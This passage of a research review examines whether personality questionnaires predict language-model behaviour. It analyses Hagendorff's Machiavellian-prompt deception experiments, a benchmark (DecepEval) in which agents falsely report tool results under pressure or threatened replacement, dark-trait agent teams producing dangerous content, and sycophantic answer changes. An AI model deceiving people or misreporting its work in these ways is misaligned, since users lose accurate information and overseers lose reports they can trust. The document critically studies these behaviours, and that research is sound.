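Sühr and colleagues tested a precondition for invariance by giving three language models a 60-item Big Five questionnaire under 100 personas. People's answers form five groups that match the five traits. None of the language models reproduced this pattern, though GPT-4 came closest. On a fit index where .95 is acceptable, the five-factor model reached .58 at best for the language models. It reached only .71 for a human sample on a similar questionnaire, so the standard is demanding. But a more detailed statistical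 model, which allows for a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, fits human answers about acceptably, and its calculation failed for every language model.

The researchers could not run the usual formal test of invariance, because it requires a statistical model of the answers that fits each group separately. Yet GPT-4's alpha was at least .90, which would normally look excellent. The study tested older language models and did not measure dark traits, so it doesn't prove that the SD3 fails in the same way.

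### Taking the test again

Bodroža and colleagues tested each model twice, five days apart. They measured agreement between the two sets of answers with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | .33 | .83 | .37 |
| GPT-3.5 | .45 | .44 | .24 |
| GPT-4 | .80 | .36 | .90 |
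| GPT-4o | .50 | .74 | .69 |
| Gemini | .89 | .24 | .66 |
| Llama 3 | .69 | .82 | .79 |
| Mixtral | .73 | −.08 | .26 |

Only 11 of the 21 values reach .60, the usual minimum for moderate agreement. Each value is also quite uncertain because each trait has only nine items.

A person's mood or circumstances may change in five days, but the developers did not update these models between the tests, so the disagreements mostly reflect randomness in how the models generate answers. Researchers can reduce this randomness by averaging many answers or by always taking the most likely one. That would make the scores more stable but not more valid, since Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable.

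### The case for reliable profiles

Some researchers think the questionnaires work well in large models trained to follow instructions. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports tests of 18 models with two personality questionnaires and 11 measures of related qualities. According to Bodroža and colleagues, larger models gave more consistent answers, and their scores correlated with other measures in the expected ways. Yes-saying can't easily explain the consistency, because it lowers alpha on a questionnaire with nearly as many reversed items as ordinary ones. One of the two questionnaires, the 300-item one that Meyer and colleagues used, has this balance.

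*MindShift* (2025) reports similar success with the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire. When prompts pushed large Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models toward or away from a trait, the scores moved in the intended direction at least 95 percent of the time. The MMPI's checks for inconsistent answers also identified models whose results were unreliable. But in the smaller models that Lee and colleagues tested, SD3 scores moved as instructed in only a third of cases, compared with 83 percent for TRAIT's dark traits.

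This evidence shows that answers to a scale's items are consistent with one another (reliability), that scores correlate more with measures of similar traits than with measures of different ones (convergent and discriminant validity), and that scores change with instructions. It doesn't establish that the questionnaires measure the same thing in models as in people.

The favorable and critical findings also contradict each other less than they appear to. Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state and found that most of the differences came from bias. Persona prompts create large differences within a single model, and a capable model can answer hundreds of items consistently with the persona it was given. A company could reasonably use a questionnaire to check that its sales model has taken up an assigned persona. However, *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026)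 found that most of its 14 models reflected personas more consistently in self-reports than in decisions.

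## A Machiavellian prompt and a lying task

In a 2023 experiment, two OpenAI models misled people far more often after reading a short passage about rivals and self-interest. This result is the source of the claim that induced Machiavellianism makes language models deceive. But the experiment did not measure Machiavellianism. The passage also gave the models a motive to lie and asked them for unethical strategies, so a changed disposition is only one possible explanation.

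### The painting and the rubber duck

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) first tested whether models could deceive at all. In one task, a burglar asks which room holds a valuable item, and the prompt says the model wants to prevent the theft. GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room 98 percent of the time.

Hagendorff then removed the burglar and the goal. In one example, a rubber duck is in the dining room and a Picasso is in the library. Robert wants to look at the painting and asks where it is. The model must point to one of the two rooms, and the prompt gives no reason to lie. In a second task, the model has a label that names a valuable item and must stick it on one of two containers before someone else looks inside. An answer counts as deceptive if it directs the other person to the cheap item.

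GPT-4 wrote 120 variants of each task with different people, places and objects. Each variant appeared in two orders, for a total of 240 answers per task. Hagendorff set the models to give their most likely answer, so random choice between tokens had almost no effect on the results.

For the Machiavellian condition, he put a passage before each task. The model had to imagine that its interests and wealth were at stake and that other people were its rivals. Before answering the question about the rooms or the label, it had to describe in about 100 words how it would get its way, even by unethical means. The passage also included wording that suppressed refusals.

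| Model and task | Deceptive answers without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, rooms | 9.17% | 53.33% |
| ChatGPT, labels | 35.83% | 49.17% |
| GPT-4, rooms | 0.42% | 59.58% |
| GPT-4, labels | 22.92% | 90.83% |

These increases are unlikely to be due to chance, although Hagendorff's statistical test overstates the certainty. It treats the rate without the passage as exactly known, but that rate is an estimate from 240 answers. For GPT-4 and the rooms, its test statistic is 20,248, while an ordinary comparison of the two sets of answers gives about 200. Even the smallest increase, from 86 to 118 deceptive answers out of 240, is statistically significant in the ordinary comparison (p ≈ .003). But all the answers to a task are variations on one story, and only one passage preceded them, so another story or passage might have had a different effect.

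ChatGPT's rates with the passage, 53 and 49 percent, may reflect guessing rather than deception. A model that guesses will mislead Robert half the time, and so will one that always picks the room mentioned first. Hagendorff treats rates near 50 percent as guessing when they come from older models. The long passage may have made ChatGPT lose track of the painting. But the ChatGPT replies that Hagendorff prints give coherent reasons for misleading people, so guessing probably doesn't fully explain its results, and it can't explain GPT-4's rate of 91 percent.

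The deception rates without the passage are also hard to interpret. Hagendorff sees them as a slight misalignment, because the models sometimes deceived without any motive. Most of the deceptive answers came from the label task, in which nobody asks for help. Someone who has to leave an emerald necklace in an unlocked room might mislabel the box out of ordinary caution.

### A trait, a situation or an instruction

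Hagendorff did not give the models a Machiavellianism questionnaire with or without the passage, so there is no direct evidence that the passage raised the trait. The passage might well have raised their scores, since in *Behind the Screen* (2024), GPT-4's Mach-IV score rose from 53 to 79 percent when researchers assigned it an untrustworthy role. But a higher score would not have shown that the score predicts lying, because the passage could have affected both the score and the lying.

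The passage may instead have changed the situation. Psychologists infer a trait from differences between people in the same situation, whereas Hagendorff compared the same model in two situations. Many people with low Mach-IV scores would also hide a painting from a rival who was after their fortune. ChatGPT's reply about Robert fits this reading, since it refers to the wealth at stake and concludes that "it would be in my best interest to mislead Robert". The reason a model gives may not be what produced its answer, but this one repeats the motive given in the passage.

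The models may also have been following an instruction, since a question about the rooms that comes after a request for unethical strategies can look like the next part of the same exercise. Hagendorff wanted a passage that hinted at deception without mentioning it, but in the printed replies, ChatGPT brought up false rumors and sabotage in its 100 words on strategy, before it reached the question. Its own plans for deceiving rivals were therefore part of the prompt when it answered.

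In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) makes a similar criticism. He compares such a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. He accepts that the experiment shows how strongly context can change a model's behavior, which matters in practice because anyone can write such a context. But he objects to treating an objective supplied by the prompt as the model's own.

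Hagendorff wrote that the study could not show how inclined models are to deceive in general. The preprint says that eliciting Machiavellianism can alter the propensity to deceive. The abstract of the journal version, *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), says more strongly that it "can trigger misaligned deceptive behavior". The Washington Times (2024) reported that Hagendorff had quantified "maladaptive" traits in ten models, but he tested the passage on only two and scored no traits. A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), says that Machiavellian prompts increased second-order deception (misleading someone who already expects a trick), but Hagendorff did not use the passage in those tasks.

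### Controls that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would test each part of the passage separately. Every version would need the same wording about refusals, or none, because that wording could also affect the answers.

| Text before the task | What a high rate of deception would suggest |
|---|---|
| A neutral passage of equal length, with 100 words to write on a harmless topic | The extra text confuses the model |
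| Rivals and wealth at stake, with no request for a strategy | A motive is enough |
| A request for unethical strategies in an unrelated setting | The model carries on with the exercise |
| A description of a cynical, emotionally detached character, with no rivals, strategy or mention of lying | The trait description itself has an effect |

Suppose GPT-4 misdirects Robert in 55 percent of cases after the rivalry text and in 1 percent after the character description. The situation would then explain nearly all of the result. If the character description alone led to misdirection in 40 percent of cases, the case for an induced trait would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if more Machiavellian characters lied more, which researchers could test with graded descriptions like those later used in the ultimatum game.

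Shkolnikov's argument suggests another check. A false answer is better evidence of deception if the model prefers it only when it brings an advantage, so Robert could ask for the rubber duck instead of the Picasso. A selfish character gains nothing by lying about a duck. If wrong answers became just as common in that version, the passage would have made the model less accurate in general.

None of these controls would show whether the model had acquired a disposition or was playing a character well. Training can change a model without a persona in the prompt, and *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* includes a lying task for models trained this way.

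### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Machiavellian passage experiment on newer models. In an interview for Marketplace's *AI is learning how to lie* (2024), Hagendorff said that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus handled complex deception tasks much better than GPT-4 had. Those tasks give the model a goal that requires deception, so they test its ability to deceive rather than its inclination to.

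The closest recent evidence comes from *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests the effect of motives without personas. It contains 1,532 pairs of work tasks for AI agents. Both versions of a task have the same facts and tools, but one adds pressure, a reward, a chance to escape checks or a conflict between goals. In one case, an editor warns that missing a deadline will mean failure and possible replacement. An agent counts as deceptive if, for example, it claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file does not exist.

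Deception increased for all nine models in all three kinds of task, by 42 percentage points on average. In the tasks that involved reporting what a tool had done, it rose from 2 to 37 percent for GPT 5.6-Sol and from 9 to 36 percent for Claude Opus 5. Rewards had the largest effect on eight of the nine models. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with human raters on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

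These results make the situational explanation of Hagendorff's experiment more plausible, because models with no dark character to play deceived more when they had a motive. But the results don't fully separate the effect of motives from that of instructions. In one of the conflict cases, a department tells the agent to preserve a conclusion that the evidence contradicts, which comes close to asking for a false report.

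Hagendorff's passage might work less well today because it is so blunt. When Xu and colleagues combined four inducements instead of using a reward alone, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7 to 19.3 percent and its refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. They tested only one model this way and always added the inducements in the same order.

### A test score beside a behavior rating

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both trait scores and behavior, whereas Hagendorff measured only behavior. It studied teams of agents, in which copies of a language model take roles such as planner and assistant and work on a task together. The main experiments ran GPT-3.5 in four software frameworks, on 200 harmless tasks and 659 dangerous ones. Some teams had no dark-trait prompt, while others had a weaker or a stronger one.

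Each agent answered the Dirty Dozen, a 12-item dark-triad questionnaire. Each item had three answer options, worth 1, 5 and 9 points, so totals could range from 12 to 108. GPT-3.5 also rated each agent's writing as safe or dangerous. These ratings cover many kinds of harmful content, so they are not a measure of deception or of exploiting a partner.

Scores and danger ratings correlated at .41, which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence that the test can identify dangerous agents in advance. But they pooled agents from different frameworks and with different prompts. A correlation of that size can arise even if scores are unrelated to danger ratings among agents that share a prompt.

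Suppose 100 agents have no dark prompt, all score 30, and 20 of them act dangerously. Another 100 have a dark prompt, all score 80, and 60 act dangerously. Let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the average scores of the dangerous and the safe agents, $s$ the standard deviation of all the scores, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of dangerous and safe agents. The formula that Zhang and colleagues used then gives

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_0}{n^2}} = \frac{67.5 - 46.7}{25}\sqrt{\frac{80 \times 120}{200^2}} \approx .41$$

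Within each group, the scores are identical and can't predict anything. The whole correlation comes from the prompt.

The actual averages show that scores and danger usually rose together when the prompt changed, but not in step.

| Framework and tasks | Dark-trait prompt | Average score | Tasks with at least one dangerous contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, harmless | None | 33 | 2% |
| | Weaker | 51 | 99.5% |
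| | Stronger | 82 | 100% |
| AutoGen, dangerous | None | 31 | 31% |
| | Weaker | 32 | 77% |
| | Stronger | 79 | 98% |
| MetaGPT, harmless | None | 34 | 0% |
| | Weaker | 60 | 3% |
| | Stronger | 80 | 57% |

On AutoGen's dangerous tasks, the weaker prompt more than doubled the danger rate, although the average score rose by only one point. In MetaGPT, the same kind of prompt nearly doubled the score but hardly changed behavior.

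Zhang and colleagues do not report a correlation within a single condition. The nearest substitute is their comparison of ten language models under the stronger prompt, although Claude 2 received some extra text. Seven of the models scored between 97 and 108. Among those seven, the share of harmless tasks in which every agent acted dangerously in the first round ranged from 0 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to 77 percent for Vicuna-13b. GPT-4 Turbo's near-maximum score of 99 did not reflect this difference. The model was still not safe, since at least one of its agents acted dangerously in 83 percent of the tasks.

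Across all ten models, the average scores correlate at .29 with the first of these danger rates and at .48 with the second. With so few models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, so a modest relation within the condition is possible but not established.

The researchers also used the score as a safeguard. A "doctor" agent rewrote the instructions of high-scoring agents and retested them, aiming for a score below 20. With this safeguard, the share of harmless tasks with a dangerous contribution fell from 100 to 22 percent. Removing the dark-trait text could have caused this drop even if the score was uninformative. Teams with no dark prompt averaged between 26 and 37, so a cutoff of 20 would also flag many ordinary agents for rewriting.

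## Dark personality profiles in the ultimatum game

Language models make more selfish offers in the ultimatum game when a prompt describes them as selfish, but the same descriptions have no consistent effect on whether the models accept an unfair offer. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, found this in 17 models, using the same game and stakes as a large human study. They argue that personality matters less to responders because the payoffs are clear, but the wording of the prompts explains the difference at least as well.

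### How the experiment worked

The 17 models have between 1 and 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download and run them. Each played a single round of the game in both roles, with €40 at stake. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping €32, and responders decided whether to accept the remaining €8.

The prompt told the model that it represented a person whose personality was defined by the Dark Factor (D), with higher values meaning more ruthless and selfish behavior. It then assigned the person a level from D1 to D5, with a short description. The D1 person rarely harms anyone, puts fairness and cooperation ahead of personal gain, and sees no excuse for selfishness. The D5 person pursues their own interests ruthlessly, will hurt or manipulate others to get ahead, and may enjoy seeing them suffer. A sixth condition, the baseline, had no personality description.

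Ferraz and colleagues ran each condition 1,000 times at each of two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses words. This produced 408,000 decisions across the two roles. Temperature changed the average rates by little more than one percentage point.

The researchers call each run an agent, but the runs repeat the same prompts to the same models. The 170,000 proposer decisions with a persona come from only 85 combinations of model and persona description. The reported margin of error, about 0.2 percentage points, therefore shows how precisely they measured these models' answers to these prompts. Other models or wordings could give quite different results.

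The baseline is also less neutral than it sounds. The full prompts appear in an earlier working paper by Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*. Baseline models were told to use their "default reasoning", but also to consider only the payoff and the chance of acceptance, and to leave values out of the decision. The printed prompt for baseline responders contains an instruction to propose a split, which is probably a printing mistake.

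### Selfish offers

| | Proposers who made the fair offer | Responders who accepted the unfair offer |
|---|---|---|
| Models, D1 | 91% | 69% |
| Models, D2 | 77% | 78% |
| Models, D3 | 42% | 92% |
| Models, D4 | 18% | 86% |
| Models, D5 | 17% | 75% |
| Models, average of the five levels | 49% | 80% |
| People, overall | 81% | 81% |

The 78 percent for responders at D2 follows from the other four levels and the average.

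The models' fair offers fell by about 74 percentage points from D1 to D5. When Ferraz and colleagues sorted the human participants into five groups by D score, fair offers fell from 90 percent in the lowest group to 34 percent in the highest, a drop of 56 points. They therefore describe the models' slope as 34 percent steeper.

The comparison assumes that a D5 description corresponds to a person in the highest group, but the study does not establish this. Ferraz and colleagues checked that neighboring descriptions differ in meaning by similar amounts, which shows that the five texts are evenly spaced, but not that they cover the same range as the human scores.

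Their regression has a similar problem. It relates the odds of a fair offer to the D level, measured in standard deviations:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{fair})}{1-P(\text{fair})} = a + \beta z, \qquad z = \frac{\text{level} - 3}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| | Models, β | Models, odds ratio | People, β | People, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers, fair offer | −1.534 | .216 | −.673 | .510 |
| Responders, acceptance | .184 | 1.202 | −.924 | .397 |

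An odds ratio of .216 means that the odds of a fair offer fall by 78 percent with each standard deviation increase in D. A standard deviation reflects how much scores naturally vary in people, but in the models it is √2 ≈ 1.41 levels because the researchers used five levels equally often. If they had tested only D2 to D4, the standard deviation would have been smaller. The odds ratios show that both effects on proposers are large and in the same direction, but not that models are more sensitive to D than people are.

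The overall rates are even less comparable. Ferraz and colleagues conclude from the models' rate of 49 percent and the human rate of 81 percent that the models' baseline tendencies are more selfish. But the models' rate is an unweighted average of five levels, two of which describe people who readily exploit others. The human rate is close to that of the lowest-scoring group, which suggests that most participants had fairly low scores. If 60 percent of the model runs had been at D1, 25 percent at D2, 10 percent at D3, 4 percent at D4 and 1 percent at D5, the models' overall rate would have been 79 percent, without any change in their behavior at each level.

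The actual baseline condition would better show how the models behave without a persona. The working paper reports that 52.6 percent of offers were fair with the baseline runs included, which implies that about 70 percent of baseline offers were fair. Even in the baseline runs, the models were told to ignore everything except money and whether the offer would be accepted.

The selfish offer was also more profitable. If 80 percent of responders accept it, keeping €32 earns .80 × 32 = €25.60 on average, compared with at most €20 from an even split. A shrewd strategist and a model that merely acts out its description would therefore make the same choice, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

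### One average, many different models

The average share of fair offers declines smoothly partly because the models switched to mostly selfish offers at different levels. Two of the 17 models made mostly selfish offers even at D1, and three still made mostly fair ones at D5. The other twelve switched in between, five of them only at D4. Many models changed abruptly, and at the higher levels twelve made the selfish offer more than 99 percent of the time.

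GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 switched even more abruptly in a small replication with 200 decisions per model in each role. Both always made the fair offer at D1 and D2 and never made it at D3, D4 or D5. The D3 person balances their own interests against those of others, so a mixture of offers would have been reasonable at that level. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer, while GPT-4.1 moved erratically between accepting and rejecting as the level changed. Both models are now out of date, but their results make it less likely that the abrupt switching is just a weakness of small models.

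The models differed even more as responders. Five models accepted the €8 every time at every level, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted it about 20 percent of the time overall. Ferraz and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in decisions each factor explained.

| Factor | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| D level | 37% | 4% |
| Model | 23% | 42% |
| D level affecting models differently | 22% | 26% |

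The 4 percent reflects D's small average effect on responders, but the last row shows that D affected individual models in different directions. In Qwen 2.5, the D level correlated at −.69 with acceptance, so that model became much more likely to reject offers as its persona grew darker.

Average acceptance rose by 23 points from D1 to D3 and then fell by 16 by D5, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it describes acceptance as uniformly high regardless of personality. Comparing only D1 with D5 hides most of this change because the rise and fall largely cancel out. A regression that can only slope one way also fails to show the rise and fall.

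The study also ranked models by how humanlike they are, but its scores are inconsistent. One passage gives DeepSeek 1.5B an overall score of .89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another gives the best models scores between .64 and .73. So the ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a model to stand in for people.

### Which way people go

Ferraz and colleagues describe the human responders inconsistently. They write in the introduction that people with high D scores were more willing to accept an unfair offer, but in the results that these people rejected it more often. The second description is correct, since it matches the original human study and the odds ratio of .397. At that ratio, if 81 percent of people with an average score accept the offer, about 63 percent of those one standard deviation higher would.

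The error affects the hypothesis that responder models with higher D levels would accept offers more often, as people supposedly do. The researchers reject it because the models did not follow the human pattern. But the models' average acceptance did rise slightly with D, with an odds ratio of 1.20. This gives the prediction about models weak support, since acceptance fell after D3 and some models accepted less often as D rose. The expected match with people has no support, because higher D makes people less likely to accept.

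### Do clear payoffs weaken personality?

Ferraz and colleagues explain the difference between the roles with an idea from personality psychology. In a "strong" situation, where incentives or rules make the best action obvious, people should behave alike whatever their personality. The responder is in such a situation because the choice is just between €8 and nothing. The proposer has to guess what the other player will tolerate, which leaves room for personality to affect the offer.

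They cite two works for the idea that strong situations dampen personality, and neither settles the matter. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, reviewed the evidence and found that it fell short of the claim. Müller and Schwieren, in *Big Five personality factors in the Trust Game*, offer more support. In their experiment, personality helped explain the behavior of first players but not of second players, whose payoffs are clearer. However, they studied Big Five traits in a different game.

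The human results are a bigger problem for the idea that clear payoffs suppress personality, because people faced exactly the same payoffs and D still had a larger effect on them as responders than as proposers (odds ratios of .397 and .510). In the working paper, Ferraz and colleagues acknowledge the clear effect in human responders and suggest that models lack the mechanisms of reciprocity and punishment that guide people. That may be true, but it is a different explanation from the clarity of the payoffs.

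### What the descriptions leave open

The prompts may have produced the difference. The D5 text describes someone who pursues their own interests at other people's expense, and one of the proposer's two options is to do that. The proposer prompt in the working paper makes the link more explicit by including, at every D level, a sample answer in which someone with low D chooses the 50:50 split because they value fairness. The responder prompt has no sample answer.

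For a responder, the D5 text describes a person whose greed favors accepting the €8 and whose spite favors rejecting it. The D1 text is also ambiguous, since a commitment to fairness favors rejecting a lopsided deal, while cooperation and a reluctance to harm favor accepting it. The D3 person acts selfishly when it seems rational but does not set out to hurt anyone, which points fairly clearly to acceptance, and acceptance was highest at D3.

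This reading also explains the differences between models. Five models rejected most offers at D1, as a person who punishes unfairness would. Qwen 2.5 accepted most offers until D4 and then rejected most of them, as a spiteful person would. Ferraz and colleagues suggest instead that safety training made models resist the most selfish roles, which would explain the drop in acceptance after D3. But proposers made selfish offers more than 80 percent of the time at those levels, so the training would have had to work when models responded to offers but not when they made them.

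A second set of prompts provides a partial test. Ferraz and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to state what each personality implied for the game, and gave them to five of the models. The new D5 responder text stated that €8 is better than nothing and that rejecting it is irrational. The new D1 text described a person who feels compelled to respond to unfair treatment even when doing so leaves them worse off.

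| Average correlation with D level | Original text | Stronger text | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers, fair offer | −.57 | −.70 | not given |
| Responders, acceptance | −.29 | +.46 | −.31 |

The D level had a larger effect on responders with the new text, even though the payoffs were the same and stated even more explicitly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that explicit payoffs weaken the effect of personality. It fits the idea that the original descriptions did not indicate whether responders should accept or reject an offer.

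The stronger text instructed dark personalities to accept and fair ones to reject, which is the opposite of what people do. This explains why it made responders more sensitive to D but moved their acceptance rates further from the human ones in all five models, a result that Ferraz and colleagues see as a paradox. With the original text, these five models had an average correlation almost identical to the human one.

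The explanation based on wording still needs a proper test, since it is easy to interpret five short texts in a way that fits known results. Researchers could keep the game unchanged and write two new personas, one greedy but indifferent to other people's losses and one spiteful but indifferent to money. If clear payoffs override personality, both should accept the €8. If the models follow the wording of the personas, the greedy one should accept and the spiteful one should reject.

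### Reasons that changed more than choices

Each model also had to justify its decision in a sentence or two. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 percent of justifications at D1 and 9 percent at D5, while "gain" rose from 30 to 73 percent. The language shifted in both roles, but responders' average acceptance did not change accordingly. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned in line with their personalities but that something kept the reasoning from affecting what responders did.

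The justifications are weak evidence about reasoning, because the models wrote them after the decision and they can't have influenced it. Some of the words may also come from the prompt, which asked for a justification based on personality traits. "Fairness", "cooperation" and "gain" all appear in the D1 description. The study counts the word "high", which rose from 4 to 72 percent, as language of self-interest, but it could come from phrases such as "my high D-Factor".

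Different reasons for the same choice need not conflict. Suppose Grace accepts the €8 because she doesn't want to cost a stranger €32, and Henry accepts it because he wants €8. Their explanations have almost nothing in common, but both fit the choice. Words and behavior conflict only when the stated reason favors the other option, for example if a model says it wants to see the proposer lose and then accepts the money.

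### Other personas in the same game

Other experiments suggest that personas can change how responders behave. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) built personas from data on individual people's behavior and found that they made models play more like humans, particularly as responders. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 four tasks, one of which was playing the responder. Across the tasks, directly strengthening patterns of activity inside the model often changed behavior more than a simple persona prompt did, although more elaborate prompts narrowed the gap. When a short persona description has little effect, the method may therefore be as much the reason as the task.

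When players have more room to bargain, personas can also affect offers less than Ferraz and colleagues found. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 games in which six models divided $10 over up to five rounds. Each player had a greedy, fair or selfless persona and chose a named strategy, such as proposing greedily, along with its offer or response. The strategies almost always matched the personas, but greedy and selfless players' shares were less extreme than the researchers had expected. They had expected a greedy proposer to ask for at least 70 percent at first and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60 percent.

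Yadav and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences tempers extreme behavior. They estimated the expected shares roughly from earlier research, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Still, a model with a greedy persona can make moderately greedy demands when it is free to ask for any amount. Ferraz and colleagues let the proposer choose only between an even split and keeping 80 percent, which may have made moderate selfishness look extreme.

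*How does AI Distribute the pie?* reports that models' choices in the ultimatum game vary but can be predicted from the stakes and whether the opponent is a human or an AI. It also reports a distinct pattern of very generous play. Ferraz and colleagues used one amount and one anonymous opponent, so their acceptance rates may not hold for larger sums or for bargaining between two AI agents.

### An assigned trait, not a measured one

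Moshagen and colleagues measure D in people with a questionnaire. Ferraz and colleagues set the models' D levels in the prompt instead, on the grounds that language models can't meaningfully complete personality questionnaires. The models' correlations therefore relate choices to an instructed level of D rather than a measured score, as in the human studies. The experiment provides good evidence that a persona prompt can change proposers' behavior, but no evidence that a model's questionnaire score predicts its behavior.

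At D5, three models still made mostly fair offers after reading the same description that led most of the others to make selfish ones almost every time, so the prompt can't account for the difference. If those three models had also scored lower on a D questionnaire while in the D5 role, the scores would have helped predict behavior beyond what could be predicted from the prompt alone.

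## Whether a model's self-description predicts its choices

Language models' general descriptions of their own personality have so far predicted their choices poorly. Their answers to questions about one specific act match what they do more closely, but much of this match depends on the answers still being in the model's context when it acts. These experiments mostly measured the Big Five and other broad traits. None gave a model a Machiavellianism questionnaire and then a chance to profit by exploiting someone, so they are only indirect evidence about dark traits.

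### Broad traits and five behaviors

*The Personality Illusion*, by Pengrui Han and colleagues, gave 12 instruction-following models a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire about self-control. The models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, which yielded five measures:

- how many of 32 cards a model turned over when good cards earned points and bad ones lost them
- how strongly it paired words such as "good" and "bad" with different social groups
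- how well its confidence in factual answers matched its accuracy
- whether it gave the same confidence rating when it looked at an answer again
- whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after hearing that the user disagreed (sycophancy)

Research on people suggested a direction for most of the links between traits and tasks. For example, agreeable people should give in to others more often. In the models, about 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the human direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Larger models matched the human direction somewhat more often, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, matching it in 82 percent of all its links.

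Each model's results came from 27 runs that differed only in a default system prompt, the temperature setting and chance. Its trait scores were therefore unlikely to vary much, which made it hard to detect whether they predicted that model's choices.

Han and colleagues also gave the models an agreeable persona, using three prompting methods from earlier research, and tested how well a run's results predicted whether the persona was present. With the other trait scores held constant, each additional standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 37. For sycophancy, the multiplier was between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on the prompting method. A persona with strong self-control likewise raised self-control scores without clearly affecting risk-taking.

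These results seem to conflict with those from the ultimatum game, where dark personas made most models' offers far more selfish, but those persona descriptions all but stated the selfish choice. An agreeable persona implies much less about moral dilemmas, because a kind person can still hold firm views about right and wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a trait label doesn't automatically affect behavior the prompt leaves open, but it doesn't show that personas can't change behavior.

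### Questions about a specific act

Broad traits predict particular acts only weakly in people too, so the mismatch might have come from the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that includes everyone from the earlier study, tested this with narrower questions based on the theory of planned behavior. The theory predicts an act from a person's intention to do it, and also considers their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how much control they think they have. The team asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether it sees itself as cautious.

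Eleven models, none among today's strongest, did four tasks, which tested risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Honesty here meant keeping confidence in line with the evidence, so a model could do well without being given a reason to lie. Before each task, the model answered questions about one of two approaches to it. For sycophancy, the approaches were relying on independent judgment and deferring when uncertain. Each model did every task 54 times, half with each approach. Its behavior scored higher the more closely it matched the approach in the questions. The prompts did not tell the model to act as it had said it would.

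When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behavior at .40 on average in the three tasks other than implicit bias. This is close to the usual correlation between people's intentions and their behavior. On each of those tasks, the Big Five trait that best predicted behavior had a correlation of only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behavior, three were statistically significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction from what was expected.

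Big Five scores were slightly better at predicting differences between models. Models that described themselves as more neurotic on average took fewer risks, as theory would predict. But there were only 11 models, and self-reported openness was even more strongly related to implicit bias, in the opposite direction to the one expected, so a developer could not safely use these scores to choose between models.

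Unlike the Big Five items, the specific questions described a way of doing the task. The researchers intended this difference, since they were testing whether specific questions work better. However, a question that describes an act can also influence whether the model does it, which makes the specific questions' success harder to interpret.

### When the answers are out of view

If a questionnaire and a task share a conversation, the probability of a given choice is

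$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{questions, answers, task};\ \theta)$$

where $\theta$ again stands for the weights. If the task comes in a new conversation, it is

$$P(\text{choice} \mid \text{task};\ \theta)$$

Answering a questionnaire doesn't change a model's weights. When the model makes its choice later in the same conversation, it can match its behavior to the questions or to its own answers, which are still in the text. When it makes the choice in a separate conversation, the answers can predict the choice only if both depend on something lasting, such as a tendency in the weights, or on other text that appears in both conversations.

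Suppose a car dealer asks a sales model whether it intends to tell customers about faults. The model says yes, and when a customer asks about the brakes in the same conversation, it mentions that they are faulty. The next customer starts a new conversation, which doesn't include the model's earlier answer. The model's honesty with the first customer therefore gives the dealer little reason to expect the same honesty with the second.

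Kocielnik and colleagues ran their experiment in both arrangements and measured how well each model's behavior in one matched its behavior in the other.

| Task and type of question | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking, intention | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sycophancy, intention | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Honesty, attitude | .67 | .53 | .45 |
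| Implicit bias, intention | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models described their intentions fairly consistently across the two arrangements (.59), so mainly their behavior changed. When the questions about independent judgment were still in the conversation, the models almost never gave in to the user. In separate conversations, several models that had held firm changed their answers 75 to 100 percent of the time. A safety test that kept the questionnaire in the conversation would have badly underestimated how easily they give in.

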